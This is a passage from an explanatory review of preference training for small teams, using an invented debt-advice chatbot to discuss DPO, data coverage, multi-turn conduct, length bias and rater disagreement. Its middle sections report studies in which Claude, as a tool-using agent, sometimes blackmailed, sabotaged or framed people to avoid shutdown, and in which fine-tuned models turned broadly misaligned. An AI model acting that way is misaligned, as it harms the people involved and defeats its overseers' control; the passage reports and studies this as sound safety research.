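The drop in KL divergence is large, as the theory predicts, but the gains in quality are smaller. Each win rate on summaries is an average of three runs, which varied by about 2.5 percentage points for the smaller model. Llama had scored 8.10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, before any of this training, so HyPO mainly avoided the damage DPO did. HyPO's summaries were also still worse than those of PPO, a standard online method, which may mean the reward model contributes something the coverage theory leaves out.

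For the invented charity, HyPO would take computing time but none of the advisers' time, and it would make the reckless chatbot much less likely. But the penalty only keeps the chatbot close to its reference model. It doesn't indicate which of the answers missing from the set are good. If the reference model tends to reply to some enquiry with eight budgeting tips, and no pair discourages this, HyPO will help to preserve that tendency.

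### Fresh pairs from the trained model

The coverage in that analysis is fixed before training begins. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines collecting preferences in rounds, with each new batch of pairs coming from the latest version of the model. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the model closer to the target. The improved model gives good answers more often, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons.

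They use a different measure of coverage, based on the features of answers. Writing it as C again and ignoring constants, the number of pairs needed to bring the error down to ε is about

- C/ε² in the worst case, if all the pairs come from the starting model
- C × log(1/ε), if each batch comes from the latest model.

For an error of 0.1, that is 100C pairs compared with 2.3C. Ordinary DPO can therefore get around the coverage problem, as online reinforcement learning can, if someone labels new answers after each round.

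The proof covers a simplified model in which a fixed list of features determines each answer's probability, and it assumes that feedback follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The size of the first batch also depends on C, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target. A small team has no practical way to measure C. If the starting model almost never asks a question before advising, on-policy pairs will contain few good examples to prefer. Demonstrations could help by making that behaviour common enough to compare.

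Kim and colleagues also describe a set of comparisons that developers can design before training. This set removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. The result favours careful selection, but designing the set requires the list of features, and nobody has such a list for tact. The invented charity could more practically save part of its labelling for replies that the chatbot writes after a first round of training.

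### When a model gets an unseen answer right

Missing answers are not always a problem, because what a model learns from some answers can also apply to others. Song and colleagues show this with a small simulation of 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numbers. The training pairs included only the first 50 answers, and the best answer was not among them. Both DPO and an online method made the best answer more probable, even though the preferred answers in the training data became less probable. The rewards depended on the 16 numbers, and the 50 answers were varied enough for that relationship to be learned from them.

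Another simulation used 500 answers with no features in common, so learning about one gave no information about the others. DPO again moved probability to answers outside the data, but this time regardless of their quality.

A language model is closer to the first simulation, since answers share words, tone and structure. If many of the invented charity's pairs favour a reply that asks a question over one that lectures, the chatbot may well prefer a reply that asks a question about council tax, even if no adviser wrote that reply. But the model may instead learn an incidental feature of the preferred answers, such as their brevity, and then favour a curt, dismissive reply.

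### How far trained conduct carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this with conduct that has much higher stakes. They investigated why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model is an agent with access to tools and can act unethically to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs.

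The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers used about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then tried to improve the answers by giving the model extra instructions as it wrote, such as to think about its role and be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers explained the ethical problem more often, while the earlier ones tended just to ignore the unethical option.

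In a different dataset, the user faced the dilemma. They could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advised them. A Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
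| Dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with better reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, with better reasoning and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | not given | 19% |

Training on the advice set therefore produced as good a test result as training on dilemmas like those in the test, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on advice also generalised better, with the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas improved the test result without a comparable improvement in the audit.

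The last row of the table complicates the lesson, because the advice set was no better than the plain dilemmas before the rewriting, although it was already just as different from the test. Its later strength must have come largely from the reasoning in the answers. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they include good reasons for the conduct. This fits the results, but other effects of the rewriting could also have contributed.

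They also trained base models on documents that discuss the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the earlier documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

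They suggest that when Claude 4 is in a situation its alignment training did not cover, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Nearly all of the alignment training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. As evidence, they point out that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. By the same reasoning, the invented debt adviser would fall back on the habits of the general assistant it started as, such as giving eight tips at once.

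When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system instructions to their reinforcement-learning exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same. The effect was small but significant. A team with a small set could similarly vary the length, spelling and context of its enquiries.

These experiments did not use small hand-selected sets. Language models wrote the advice data, which alone was four times the size of LIMA's training set, and the dilemmas tested ethics rather than tone. The invented charity could still include reasons in its preferred answers with little extra effort. For example, the reply that asks about a formal notice could add that losing the flat is the most urgent risk. The advisers could then test whether this helps with the situations they held back, and whether it makes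 the replies too long.

### Why the same examples can teach different things

A set of examples is usually consistent with more than one principle. If an assistant asks questions before giving advice in three thousand example replies, it could be doing so to understand the person or to avoid committing itself. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's earlier training can affect which principle it learns. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on generated documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

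The same hand-selected set may therefore lead to different behaviour in situations it does not contain when a team changes its base model, even if the new model does equally well on familiar enquiries. The team should repeat its tests on the held-back situations after every change of model.

Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging than *Teaching Claude Why*. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from the company that ran the experiments on advice and stories, seven months after it published them. Broad transfer is evidently possible with the right data, but even a developer with far more resources than a charity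 can't rely on it.

There is also evidence that training transfers to situations closer to those it covered. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But every fault already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. A fault such as "moralises about spending" has no benchmark, so a team would have to build one before using this approach.

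### Broad changes that nobody intended

Training on a narrow set of examples sometimes changes a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, which is within the size range of a hand-selected set. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

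According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the misalignment disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so what the model learned depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as on the code itself.

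Later work has produced the effect with wrong advice in many fields, including one close to debt advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. If the invented charity filled out its set with public forum posts that recommend gambling on shares to clear a debt, the harm might spread beyond finance.

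Such rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on a small set of questions, the LLM judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). A model that fine-tuning has made less competent can also look misaligned. The paper's benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

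For 12 of the 13 harmful training sets in EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues also trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no emergent misalignment. This should reassure developers of ordinary chatbots, because it shows that the content of the answers matters and that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause the misalignment.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad. One account is that the model treats the examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them, then answers everything as that author would. Another is that the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a set of directions in the model's internal states that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning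 reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in a model without such fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. These results support the idea that narrow training can bring out a character the model already contains.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal states on a test question could be used to predict how well the fine-tuned model would score on it. The damage from fine-tuning is therefore partly predictable, though not from the training examples alone.

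Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed a model broadly, while 10,000 examples of resisting temptation hardly changed Claude, even on similar dilemmas. If models treat examples as evidence about an author, part of the reason may be that Claude already resisted in 78% of runs, so more examples of resisting added little information. An assistant that writes insecure code without warning the user is much more surprising. But the experiments used different models, data and tests, and nobody has tested this explanation.

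A carefully checked set of good answers is also very different from thousands of harmful ones, so the invented charity's chatbot is unlikely to start praising crime. Milder side effects are more likely, such as the religious framing that NADA's judges noticed in answers to general questions. However, Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which examples that looked innocent individually, including expressions of taste in art and other aesthetic matters, produced emergent misalignment.

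The invented charity should therefore test its chatbot on questions that have nothing to do with debt, such as a request for a recipe or for help with a quarrel between friends. It could also borrow the comparison from EMERGE and train a second chatbot on the same enquiries, with answers from a general assistant. If both chatbots start answering recipe requests by asking about the user's budget, the enquiries are the likely cause. If only the chatbot trained on the advisers' answers does this, the charity should look for the cause in those answers.

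## Conduct over a whole conversation

Debt advisers rarely solve a client's problem in one reply. They pace the conversation, remember what the client has told them, leave the client some of the work, change their advice only for good reasons, and end with a clear next step. A preference pair compares two versions of a single reply, so a set of pairs can miss most of this conduct, even if it covers the client's situation well.

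### Six good replies and a failed conversation

In an invented conversation, a woman tells the charity's chatbot that she owes money on three credit cards and has a court letter to answer by Friday. She later writes that she isn't sleeping, that she doesn't know where her money goes, and that a friend once ignored a letter like this and nothing happened. The chatbot replies six times:

| Reply | Judged alone | In the conversation |
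| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tells her to answer the letter by Friday and asks what else worries her | Puts the urgent risk first | A good start |
| 2. Sympathises about her sleep and asks how long she has been struggling | Kind, with one short question | Drops the letter without checking that she knows how to answer it |
| 3. Drafts a monthly budget for her from typical figures | Clear and practical | Saves her from looking at her own spending |
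| 4. Asks whether any lender has gone to court | A sensible question about card debts | She answered it in her first message |
| 5. Admits that it can't predict her case and says the choice is hers | Honest, with no moralising | Gives up correct advice for no good reason |
| 6. Wishes her good night and invites her back | Warm | Ends two days before the deadline with no next step |

If she now ignores the letter, the court may decide against her without hearing her side.

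The prompt in a preference pair can contain the whole conversation so far, and advisers who read it would catch some of these failures, such as the fourth reply asking for something the woman has already said and the fifth undermining the first. But they could not see what happens next, so they might well judge the ready-made budget more helpful than a reply that asked her to list her own spending, even though she later couldn't keep to the budget.

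If advisers wrote all the earlier messages in those prompts, every prompt shows a conversation that is going well, and the chatbot isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### What 3,009 pairs changed

Preference training has generally been limited to single replies, according to *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating realistic dialogue. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) provide a useful test of what this leaves out, with a set almost the same size as the invented charity's.

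In one study, researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on whole dialogues that move between a task, such as making a booking, and small talk. They then used DPO on 3,009 pairs of next replies labelled by a language model. For small talk, an LLM judge preferred the model's replies to GPT-4o's in 23.2% of comparisons before DPO and 40.9% after it. The judge also found the model's changes of subject more natural after DPO. But DPO barely changed how often the model successfully returned to what it had been doing before an interruption, which went from 0.856 to 0.859 times per dialogue.

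One reason is that the model had little left to gain, since it attempted only 0.977 returns per dialogue and supervised training had already taught it to return. Models that Yoon and colleagues trained on two older collections, which lacked such returns, never started a change of mode.

The measure is also lenient because it counts any return to task mode, and only about 34% of the successful returns resumed the same task. A debt-advice chatbot that chatted about the weather and then turned to a store card instead of the court letter could still be counted as a success.

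### Dialogues between teachers and a simulated student

Whole dialogues written by experts can show a chatbot how to pace a conversation. For Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026), in *CONVOLEARN*, certified American teachers tutored "Jamie", a 12- or 13-year-old played by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each conversation began with a question about Earth science and ran for 20 messages, ten from each side. The teachers practised particular skills from six groups, which the researchers call dimensions:

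- **Cognitive engagement:** using questions and hints so that the student does the thinking.
- **Formative assessment:** checking understanding along the way and adapting to it.
- **Accountability:** asking for evidence and reasons.
- **Cultural responsiveness:** connecting the subject to the student's background.
- **Metacognition:** helping students notice how they think and learn.
- **Power dynamics:** sharing control and building on the student's ideas.

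The simulated student limited what the teachers could demonstrate. Cultural responsiveness makes up only 9% of the dialogues, partly because teachers struggled to connect lessons to a student that had no background.

The released dataset has 2,134 dialogues. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku rated them, and the researchers kept the best 1,250 for fine-tuning. They trained on 85% of these. Each teacher message became a demonstration, with all the earlier messages as its prompt. With ten teacher messages per dialogue, that makes roughly 10,000 demonstrations.

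Another 31 teachers then rated dialogues from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and two commercial models, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, Mistral averaged 3.49, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.56 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82. Gemini's lead over both others was statistically significant, but Claude's lead over Mistral was not. Mistral did well for such a small model, although the commercial models had only a short prompt naming the skill, and newer models have since replaced them.

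The teachers did not rate Mistral without the fine-tuning, so their ratings don't measure how much the dialogues improved it. The test dialogues were only four turns long, too few to test much pacing or memory. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that imitation can teach a model to sound like a good tutor without teaching it when to use each technique.

There is some evidence that the dialogues capture more than a manner of speaking. The researchers trained a classifier on them and applied it to transcripts of real mathematics lessons. Its scores correlated weakly with several expert ratings of the teaching, and the highest correlation was 0.26.

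### Transcripts of real tutoring

Real conversations avoid the problem of an invented student. Perczel and colleagues used TeachLM's 100,000-hour archive to compare human tutors with off-the-shelf models over whole sessions. Besides writing longer turns, the models differed from the tutors in these ways:

| Measure | Human tutors | Most off-the-shelf models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
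| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skills before a coding project | nearly always | 50–80% of the time |

Fine-tuning doubled the student's share of the words and increased the number of turns by 50%. Even a model that started at 80 turns would reach 120, well short of the human tutors. Some of that gap may be because the human sessions were video calls rather than text chats.

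The gap in learning about the student also remained large, but the measure overstates it because it counts the facts that came up in the original human conversation, and another good tutor would have uncovered somewhat different ones.

Two of the three researchers run the company that owns the archive. The researchers tested the models mainly on a simulated student, and the only people who tried them were on the company's team. Perczel and colleagues describe their measures as proxies for good teaching, not goals in themselves. A debt-advice chatbot that needed 150 turns to deal with a court letter would be failing.

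### Holding a position without becoming stubborn

In the fifth reply of the invented conversation, the chatbot abandoned good advice after one anecdote. The charity could add pairs in which the preferred answer keeps to the good advice, but Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that training only on pairs of this kind can make a model reject valid corrections too.

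Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Three successive messages then argued for a wrong answer if its first answer was right, or for the right answer if its first was wrong. On the knowledge questions, the untrained model switched to the suggested answer almost every time, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The researchers then built two kinds of preference set. In the resist-only set, the preferred answers rejected misleading arguments. The holistic set added nearly as many pairs in which the preferred answer accepted a valid correction. They trained the model with DPO on increasing amounts of each:

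| Training set | Questions | Pairs | Knowledge: valid corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: valid corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Resist-only | 236 | 5,404 | 92.3% | 72.1% | 64.8% | 13.6% |
| Resist-only | 472 | 10,764 | 50.2% | 24.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
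| Resist-only | 708 | 16,124 | 27.6% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Resist-only | 943 | 21,441 | 21.0% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Resist-only | 1,122 | 25,610 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic | 236 | 10,234 | 96.5% | 84.3% | 86.4% | 24.6% |
| Holistic | 472 | 20,382 | 94.2% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 18.9% |
| Holistic | 708 | 30,530 | 91.5% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 15.5% |
| Holistic | 943 | 40,635 | 91.0% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 14.9% |
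| Holistic | 1,122 | 48,332 | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

The full resist-only set made the model almost impossible to mislead, but the model also rejected nearly 99% of valid corrections to its unsafe answers. The holistic set worked much better on safety, but on knowledge the model still abandoned almost three quarters of its right answers.

A likely reason is that the model often lacked the relevant knowledge. It initially got only 37% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 72% of the safety questions. A model that can't distinguish valid corrections from misleading ones can learn to change its answers more or less often, but not to change them only when the correction is valid. The test also used the same kinds of argument as the training data, and real users are less predictable.

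The invented charity should therefore write pairs of both kinds. The chatbot should hold its position when the woman mentions her friend's luck, but change it if she rereads the letter and finds that it came from a collection agency, not a court. The chatbot would also need the charity's documents on court letters, because pairs about firmness would not teach it the rules, however many there were.

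### Judging a reply by what follows

To find out whether a reply helps later in the conversation, developers can simulate the rest. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, tried this with motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about change. Their program builds each pair as follows:

1. The chatbot writes several possible replies to a simulated patient.
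2. For each reply, the chatbot and the patient continue the conversation for five more messages.
3. A language model scores each continuation for the patient's satisfaction and for the working alliance, meaning the relationship between patient and therapist.
4. The reply that led to the highest score becomes the preferred answer, and the one that led to the lowest becomes the rejected answer. The program drops the pair if the scores are too close.
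5. The conversation continues from the preferred reply.

This produces an ordinary preference pair for DPO, but its label depends on how the conversation went afterwards. The original Llama-2-7B model scored 3.45 on average, the best model trained without the five-message look-ahead scored 3.78, and the best model trained with it scored 3.98. The two trained models differed significantly only on working alliance.

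GPT-3.5 both simulated the patients and judged the chatbot, so the chatbot may have learned to get high scores from GPT-3.5 rather than to counsel people. A therapist who "took charge of the conversation" also scores higher on one questionnaire item, which is odd because the patient is supposed to lead this kind of counselling.

Training with look-ahead also shortened the average conversation from 43.7 turns to 34.4. Baruch and colleagues interpret this as better focus, whereas TeachLM's developers counted longer conversations as an improvement. A team can use conversation length as a measure only after it decides what its conversations should achieve.

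Another approach scores the whole dialogue. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) adds up a score for each turn, R₁ to Rₙ, with weights ω₁ to ωₙ:

R = ω₁R₁ + ω₂R₂ + … + ωₙRₙ

The program samples a group of dialogues and makes the ones with higher totals more likely. The charity could weight a clear next step at the end more heavily than a friendly opening. But if people only compare two complete dialogues, their choice doesn't show which replies led them to prefer one dialogue.

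That may be why whole-dialogue methods brought only limited gains in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025), which tested chatbots that recommend products. Methods that simulated branching conversations, as Baruch and colleagues did, made the chatbot worse, probably because the scores were noisy. The paper's own method, which judges individual replies by whether they meet the simulated user's expectations, did best. It needed 500 simulated dialogues, compared with 1,000 for the whole-dialogue methods and 2,500 for the branching ones.

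The invented charity's advisers could do something similar by hand. They would read a finished conversation, find the first reply that sent it in the wrong direction and write a better one. In the woman's conversation, they might replace the second reply with one in which the chatbot sympathises and then checks that she knows how to answer the letter. The original and the replacement would form a preference pair, which the advisers would have made knowing how the conversation ended.

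### What simulated users get wrong

Most of these methods depend on a language model that simulates the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how 451 people and 31 simulators handled the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent.

The simulators made the agent's job too easy. They tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as far more human-like than people did.

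Better models did not reliably simulate people more accurately. When the researchers described their findings in a simulator's prompt, some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulators were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A charity that relied on them could overlook problems that affect some clients more than others.

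Training on real conversations may help. TeachLM's developers found that a student simulated by prompting alone wrote 66 words per turn, while people talking to GPT-4 wrote about 26. Fine-tuning the simulator on real students' words brought its turns closer to the human length. However, Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators trained specifically to behave like users or people, and these did not close the gap.

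Simulated conversations can still reveal things that single replies cannot. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), an agent helping a simulated decision-maker settle on a schedule averaged 0.70 when limited to one reply, while agents that could hold a full conversation averaged 0.93. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluation, though it still calls tests with real users the gold standard. The invented charity could use simulators to find obvious failures, such as repeated questions, and ask real people to test the rest. Its simulated clients should sometimes write only three words, hide a debt, get angry or leave halfway through.

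### The cost of whole conversations

Long dialogues take experts much longer to produce and check than single replies. *CONVOLEARN* recruited 500 teachers, of whom 323 completed all their tasks. It collected 3,076 conversations, but only 1,250 (41%) ended up in the fine-tuning set. Some of the rest were incomplete, and others showed signs that a teacher had pasted in AI-written text. Language models, rather than people, rated the dialogues.

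3,000 comparisons of single replies would cost the invented charity $3,000 at the earlier estimate of $1 each. If an adviser needs ten minutes to compare two whole conversations, 3,000 such comparisons would take 500 hours and cost $15,000.

The charity probably doesn't need that many. LIMA improved markedly with 30 added dialogues, and LearnLM-Tutor's developers used only a small number of golden conversations. The advisers could write 30 complete conversations as demonstrations, then read 200 of the chatbot's conversations and replace the first reply that went wrong in each. At ten minutes per conversation, reading and correcting the 200 would take about 33 hours.

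## What a choice between two answers leaves out

When an adviser compares two answers, the resulting pair records which one they preferred, but not why, how strongly, or whether other advisers and the people in debt would have made the same choice. A chatbot trained on such pairs may learn to favour answers for a reason that none of the advisers had in mind.

### One choice, several possible reasons

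Suppose every preferred answer in a set is warmer, longer and more accurate than the rejected one, by one point on each quality. A simple reward model multiplies each quality by a weight and adds up the results. Here are three such models, each tested on a new comparison between a short answer that is warm and accurate and a long one that is neither:

| Weights | Margin on the training pairs | Margin for the short, good answer |
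| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth 1, length 1, accuracy 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy 3, the rest 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Length 3, the rest 0 | 3 | −3 |

All three models fit the training pairs equally well, but the last one gives the long, bad answer the higher score. DPO has the same problem, because its loss also depends only on the margin. Ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would not help. The advisers need pairs in which the qualities do not occur together, such as a short, accurate answer chosen over a long, inaccurate one.

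### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, traces it to the way developers make preference data. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. Large models also write more than small ones, so pairs that mark a large model's answer as better than a small model's tend to favour the longer answer too. In one set of Qwen pairs that *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. But lengths were nearly equal in the set that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, where preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

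People reward length too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds of a participant choosing it by 1.57, though some of the longer replies may have been more useful. In the original PRISM study, the chatbots were instructed to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. Training on those ratings still lengthened the average first reply from 306 to 355 characters.

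A team can begin testing for length bias by counting how often the preferred answer is the longer one. The invented charity would probably find that its advisers favour shorter answers, since they prefer one short question to eight tips. If always choosing the shorter answer matched 85% of their labels, the charity would have good reason to worry that its chatbot would be curt.

The next test varies length and keeps the content fixed. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. An older model preferred the correct answer much more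 often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, preferred it less often when it was wordy, so they had overcorrected. The charity's advisers could write short and long versions of 50 good replies, pair both versions of each with the same bad reply, and check whether the chatbot's implicit reward favours the good reply at either length.

Developers should also compare finished chatbots using replies of equal length. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PsyCoPref, their set of 34,329 counselling pairs. DPO raised its win rate against GPT-4o from 29.3% to 72.9%. When they told the model to match the length of GPT-4o's replies, its win rate fell to 49.3%. A version also trained on new pairs of its own answers fell less, from 87.0% to 77.0%. The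 length instruction may have harmed the replies in other ways, since the win rate of the model before DPO also fell, from 29.3% to 18.5%.

### How Olmo 3 limited length

The Olmo team removed every chat and multi-turn pair whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Without this filter, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs. The team tried several cut-offs and chose among the resulting models by their scores, answer length and how the answers read.

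The filter made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on some tests, especially in mathematics. In informal trials, the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers. Later, reinforcement learning went more smoothly when it started from the concise model, and it produced better final scores. The developers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the training limit of 8,000 tokens.

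This filter would remove the pairs that train the invented charity's chatbot to ask questions, because a 40-token question and a 400-token list of tips differ by far more than 100 tokens. The charity would do better to balance those pairs with others in which a full explanation is preferred to a curt reply.

Length bias is the easiest to measure, but there are others. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. A debt adviser often has to admit uncertainty, so if the charity uses a general reward model to filter its pairs, it should check whether the model has this bias.

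### What a 60% majority means

Suppose 60% of the charity's advisers choose answer A over answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same whether every adviser found the answers nearly equal and would choose A six times out of ten, or three in five firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B.

When 60% of choices favour one answer, every adviser may lean slightly towards it, or 60% of advisers may firmly prefer it while 40% firmly prefer the other. Asking more advisers will not show which is true, because two randomly chosen advisers would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in both situations. It would help if the charity asked each adviser twice, since the two choices would match 52% of the time if everyone leans slightly and 100% of the time if the groups are firm. Asking how much better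 the chosen answer is would also help.

How strongly users prefer an answer matters. If they all have only a slight preference, either answer will do. If they are as firmly divided as the advisers, a chatbot that always gives A will disappoint two in five of them, and a third answer might serve everyone better.

Recording only the majority's choice makes the problem worse, because training then keeps widening the margin past 0.41. The charity could instead enter all five votes, as three pairs with A preferred and two with B preferred. The loss would then be lowest at a margin of 0.41, but the set would still not show which situation produced the votes.

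### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two sets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Leaving out cases where people had at most a slight preference, they found disagreement in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, often more than one per pair:

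| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements between raters are differences in taste or interpretation, so more careful raters would not remove them. But reward models trained on the pairs favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when training used every individual vote.

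Experts disagree as well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to agree on the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. Disagreement was among the highest on replies about suicide and self-harm, and lowest on those about ADHD.

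Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good practice. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third put cultural context first. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because they did not state outright that the user was talking to an AI. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, so an average of their scores would match neither standard.

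Preference pairs avoid part of this problem. Two experts can agree about which of two answers is better even if one of them scores everything lower. In PsyCoPref, two therapists chose the same answer in 87% of 200 pairs. However, Zhang, Eack and Chen had already dropped pairs with close scores, which are probably the ones therapists would disagree about. NADA's judges also compared answers side by side, and their agreement was still low.

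People can also make the same choice for different reasons. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) describes how two clinical experts compared counselling replies written by language models. In one case they made opposite choices because one wanted a more gradual reply and the other worried about blurring the boundary between therapist and client. A single label would record one expert's choice but leave out both experts' reasons.

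### What a team loses by dropping contested cases

When a small team drops pairs because its reviewers disagree on them, it changes the mix of situations in the set. NADA's reviewers dropped some examples they could not settle, and the public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

Suppose 150 of the invented charity's 3,000 pairs concern self-harm, and the advisers disagree on 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. Dropping every contested pair would leave 2,340 pairs, 60 of them on self-harm, so the share on self-harm would fall from 5% to 2.6%. If the charity also dropped contested cases from its test questions, the test would not reveal the gap.

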